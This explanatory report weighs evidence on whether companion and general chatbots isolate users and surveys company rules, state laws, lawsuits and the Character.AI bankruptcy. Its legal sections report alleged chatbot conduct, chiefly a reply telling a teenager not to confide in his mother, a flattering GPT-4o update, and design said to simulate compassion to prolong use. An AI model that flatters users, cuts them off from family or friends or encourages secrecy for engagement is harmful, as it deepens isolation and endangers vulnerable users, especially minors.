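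The size of the effect is uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in, and people paid $80 to give up AI may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. More of the one-day group dropped out (26%, against 14%), though the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for that. About a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had broken the ban at some point, which probably made the measured effect too small. People who suddenly lose a tool may also ask for more help than people who never had it. In that case, the extra contact would partly reflect the interruption and would overstate how much ChatGPT had reduced their contact with other people.

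When people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had opened their accounts earlier, but the amount of time they had spent on it each day made no difference. This fits poorly with the trial by Fang and colleagues, because if heavy daily use were what made people lonely, the heaviest users should have gained most from quitting. The selection effect offers a simple explanation, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more each day without it being the main reason they are lonely.

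### Teenagers and young adults

Almost all of this evidence comes from adults, while several of the lawsuits concern teenagers. The evidence on teenagers is mainly from surveys. A Common Sense Media survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that roughly three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion by 2025, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. These figures don't measure how using a companion affects teenagers' friendships.

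Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the other 7% had used AI as a companion, nearly four fifths of companion users would still have had such a friendship. But they could be seeing much less of their friends than before, and a single survey would not detect that.

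More than a third of the young people that the Christian youth organization Young Life surveyed in 11 countries had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). The finding is less alarming because the comparison is with only some friends or relatives, and many teenagers would also rather confide in a diary than in certain relatives.

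### Small averages and rare cases

The average effects in these studies are small or absent, while the cases in court are extreme. Both can be true if serious harm is limited to a small share of users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It was looking for emotional reliance, which it describes as possible "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

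That is about one in 670 ChatGPT users, or more than a million people a week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) gives that total for a different group that OpenAI also put at 0.15%, users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people may belong to both groups.

The estimate is rough, and OpenAI warns that rare conditions are hard to count. For example, if 1,500 of a million users really are heavily attached, a detector that finds 80% of them will flag 1,200 and miss 300. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, that adds about 1,000 people, so almost half of those flagged will be mistakes. The estimate also measures signs of attachment, not whether people stopped seeing their friends.

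Suppose the estimate is right, and each of those people spends 20 fewer hours a week with friends and family because of ChatGPT, while nobody else is affected. Average contact across all users would fall by less than two minutes a week, too little for any of the trials described here to detect. A trial of a thousand typical ChatGPT users would include one or two of the people affected. A trial that finds no average harm is therefore weak evidence against rare severe harm, though it isn't evidence for it either.

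Because averages can hide a minority, Kirk and colleagues also looked for participants who became sadder to leave the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early sign of dependency. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects. The pattern fit 23% of all participants, so many of them were probably fine.

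Most of this research measures how much people use a chatbot, or how it behaves in general, and doesn't record whether it discouraged them from seeing anyone. Fang and colleagues came closest, using software to label each of ChatGPT's messages. In text chats, it labeled 23% as reminding users of the value of human connection and 15% as suggesting a social activity. Those rates look high for a trial in which a third of the participants had impersonal topics, so the software may have overcounted. They still suggest that GPT-4o, the model several of the families blame, often encouraged users to spend time with other people in ordinary use. But the researchers used the labels to compare text with voice and didn't test whether people who got such advice went out more.

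The chat-log studies described earlier have the opposite problem, because they record what the chatbot said but not whom the user went on to see. Answering the families' question would take both kinds of record for the same people. Zhao and colleagues may already have both, since they asked participants almost every day how many people they had talked to and also collected their ChatGPT conversations.

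## What have companies and governments done about it?

Since the first lawsuits, companies and lawmakers have changed what some chatbots may say, who may use them and whom a company alerts in a crisis. Most of these measures deal with self-harm, users' ages or whether people know they are talking to a machine, and only a few deal with isolation itself.

### Limits on what a chatbot may say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 version has a passage headed "Respect real-world ties," which forbids any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions," even if the user sees the model as a companion. The passage has the highest rank in the document, so neither users nor businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override it.

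The examples resemble the conduct alleged in the lawsuits. In one, a user feels like giving up on friends who "never understand me anyway." A good reply points out that friends who don't get it right away may still care, and asks whether the user has told them how they feel. A bad one suggests focusing on "what you already have here with me." In another bad reply, the model tells a user who has romantic feelings for it, "I see you like they never could."

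Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT told him much the same thing about his mother. OpenAI published the passage about six months after he died and describes it as making "longstanding goals more explicit." That description could help the plaintiffs, because if the goal was longstanding, the replies they quote fell short of a standard the company already had.

OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model in an update that its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to October 3. The company estimated that the update cut replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80% in real use. Automated grading scored the new model at 97% on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, against 50% for the August version. Clinicians who rated replies to hard conversations found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o.

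These figures have different baselines, so the gap between 80% and 42% may not mean much. The clinicians' figure is still more informative, because in the automated test OpenAI graded the model against guidelines used to train it. A 42% cut leaves more than half of the undesired replies, at least in hard conversations. OpenAI also reports over 95% reliability in long conversations, but only for self-harm and suicide. It gives no such figure for emotional reliance, which tends to build up over a long time.

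OpenAI's sample of a good reply shows how hard the rule is to apply. When a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people, the model replies that it is there to add to what people give them, "not replace them," and that it can be there anytime. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question might help the user work out what is going wrong with other people, but it also keeps the conversation going.

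OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models now cover emotional reliance. This may matter more than the October figures, since the company had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, and kept the substance of its rule on real-world ties. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article comparing the two versions, the model should encourage users' involvement with the people around them and not become a substitute for relationships, as far as this fits the user's goals. That qualification allows for an adult who has good reasons to avoid a relative, but it could also weaken the rule for a user who says their goal is to stop talking to their friends.

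The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also tells the model to distinguish what a user has said from what the model has inferred, which might discourage it from claiming to know someone better than their family does. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the old and new versions are similar in philosophy and in practice, but objects that OpenAI removed "love humanity" as though it were a matter of style. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

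Making an existing companion chatbot less intimate can hurt the people who are attached to it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study that found some users grieve when a companion's personality changes. This is a reason to make such changes gradually, but a weak reason to avoid them, because the grief partly results from the attachment they are meant to prevent.

The closest legal equivalent to OpenAI's rule is Washington State's House Bill 2225, a companion chatbot law that legislators passed in 2026 and is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques when the user is a minor. The techniques it lists include promoting isolation from family or friends and encouraging a minor to keep information from parents or other trusted adults.

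The item on secrecy describes almost exactly the reply that told Adam Raine it was wise not to open up to his mother. The item on isolation may be harder to enforce, because it concerns output designed to isolate, and sycophancy can isolate a user unintentionally. The protections for minors would not cover adults such as Zane Shamblin and Hannah Madden, and OpenAI could dispute whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

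A law like Washington's is open to a free-speech challenge that a company's own rule isn't, because the state would be deciding what a chatbot may tell a teenager about their parents. The early ruling in *Garcia* gives Washington only limited support. Washington's best argument is probably that it is regulating how a commercial product treats children, and that people remain free to give the same advice.

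### Limits on who may use it

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by November 25, starting with a limit of two hours a day. According to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers.

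For the minors it identifies, Character.AI's ban addresses isolation more thoroughly than a rule about wording can, because it also reduces the time they spend with chatbot characters instead of other people. But the ban covers only one app. A 15-year-old who loses a companion on Character.AI may call a friend, install another companion app or open ChatGPT. A count of the teenagers who left Character.AI would not show which of these they did.

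OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT but tries to identify them. In January 2026 it began rolling out a system that estimates from account signals whether a user is under 18. If so, the system applies extra restrictions, mostly on content such as sexual role-play and self-harm. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age. The October 2026 Model Spec goes a little further for users aged 13 to 17 by calling for trusted adults to be brought in when safety is at stake, 日本時事新聞 reports. This would address isolation in a crisis, but not during the months of withdrawal that may come before one.

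U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The bill would make a ban like Character.AI's federal law, barring companies from offering AI companions to minors and requiring them to verify users' ages.

To keep minors out, a company has to check adults' ages too. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about a pregnancy or an abusive husband may not want to hand over identification first. A ban could also deprive lonely teenagers of some relief, if companion chatbots help them as they helped the people De Freitas and colleagues studied. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have restricted companion chatbots for children, saying it might unintentionally ban minors from using such tools altogether.

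The objection that bans cut off useful access is stronger for general-purpose chatbots than for companions. A teenager who can't use ChatGPT loses help with chemistry as well as a confidant. One who can't use a romantic character on Character.AI loses much less, and there is little evidence that such characters help teenagers.

### Bringing other people in

In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off its memory. Parents can't read the conversations. If OpenAI's systems detect signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parent.

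An alert is the only one of these remedies that directly puts another person in touch with the user. It is also the closest to what Adam Raine said on March 27 that he wanted, which was for someone to find out and stop him. But the trigger is self-harm, so a teenager who has dropped every friend and talks to ChatGPT for six hours a night would not set it off without mentioning self-harm. The alert also works only if the family has linked the accounts. The teenager has to agree to the link and can undo it later, though the parent then gets a notice.

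Some teenagers are unsafe at home. An alert about a gay teenager's distress could reveal his sexuality to a father who would throw him out. A girl whose stepfather hits her may need to keep her plans from him until she has reached a teacher. Advice not to tell a parent is good advice for her, so a law or safety team would be wrong to treat all such advice as manipulation.

Letting users choose the person would avoid some of this. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring a way for teenagers to name a trusted emergency contact, under parental oversight. The contact could be an aunt or a school counselor, if the parents allow it. The Model Spec's phrase "trusted adults" is better than "parents" for the same reason, and Washington's law also mentions adults other than parents. None of these solves the problem for teenagers who trust no adult, who may be the most likely to confide in a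 chatbot.

Alerts could also change what teenagers are willing to tell ChatGPT. If they expect it to alert their parents, some will talk to a friend instead, which would be a success. Others will use a chatbot that has no alerts, or will tell nobody.

### Reminders and reporting

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires similar disclosure when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours. Both states require operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. OpenAI has added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions, for adults as well as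 minors.

Telling users that a chatbot isn't human does little to reduce isolation. Adam Raine knew that ChatGPT was a machine. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person and won't be shocked or tell their friends, and a notice would only confirm this.

Break reminders are more relevant because they might reduce use, but a reminder is much weaker than the two-week block that Zhao and colleagues tested. California's three-hour interval is also long. Adam averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, so on an average day the rule would have produced one reminder if he had used it without stopping, and none if he had split the time into two equal sessions.

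An early version of California's SB 243 would have dealt with engagement more directly by barring rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep people coming back, but legislators removed that provision. Californians harmed by a violation of the law can sue, but they can't sue under it just because a chatbot told a boy that his brother doesn't know him.

SB 243 also requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Like OpenAI's count of referrals in *Raine*, this number doesn't show whether the chatbot encouraged users to talk to people they knew. It would be more useful for operators to sample conversations in which users mention family or friends, and report how often the chatbot encouraged contact and how often it discouraged it. Huang and colleagues have already shown that researchers can test models for something similar.

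### Investigations and suits by states

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders are part of a study and are not accusations of lawbreaking. If the answers become public, they could help show whether the companies tracked users' emotional attachment and what they did about it.

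That month, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia also testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, introduced the GUARD Act six weeks later.

State attorneys general have gone further, but most of their allegations are not about isolation. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 and in October released passages it had redacted. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports exchanges from 2025 about self-harm and eating. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behavior on the current app and could not. That is mildly encouraging about the company's newer safeguards, but one journalist's attempts can't rule out rare failures.

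Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share long identical passages. Their main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. The states also allege that users became dependent on ChatGPT, and they cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement.

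Arizona's allegation is the closest to the families' claim. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that the state alleges ChatGPT invited minors to confide personal details but sometimes discouraged them from telling relatives or friends the same things. Arizona also challenges ChatGPT's design, which it says simulates compassion to prolong use. OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it is still strengthening them.

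A state that sues OpenAI over its safety claims has a legal advantage over the families, who have to persuade a court that ChatGPT's words to a user are part of a defective product. The state can focus on what OpenAI itself told parents, and the First Amendment gives little protection to false advertising. But OpenAI could comply with a ruling on those claims by changing only its advertising. Arizona's challenge to ChatGPT's design could also require changes to the chatbot itself.

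### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, to keep operating while it sold its business. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The statement doesn't separate the cost of the lawsuits from the cost of losing teenage users, so we can't tell from the bankruptcy whether a companion chatbot company can afford to exclude minors.

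Two days later, a bipartisan group of states asked the court to protect children and other consumers in any sale, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have since objected to the sale of user data. The states say the data includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The histories come with user profiles and the risk scores that Character.AI assigned to users it had flagged.

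Giella reports that a company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors offered $10 million for the consumer platform and the data, which is less than 50 cents for each American account. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's technology and intellectual property. The court scheduled an auction for December 1 in case other bidders came forward.

The states object that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data. Character.AI says its privacy policy still protects users, who can delete their accounts. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to review the sale.

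The dispute strengthens the privacy objection to age checks, because a company that collects identification may later have to sell what it owns. It also matters for isolation, because teenagers told these characters things they had told nobody else, and a buyer could use those chats to build a more persuasive companion. Character.AI itself decided to end open-ended chat for minors, so a new owner could bring it back unless a law, a settlement or the terms of the sale prevent it.
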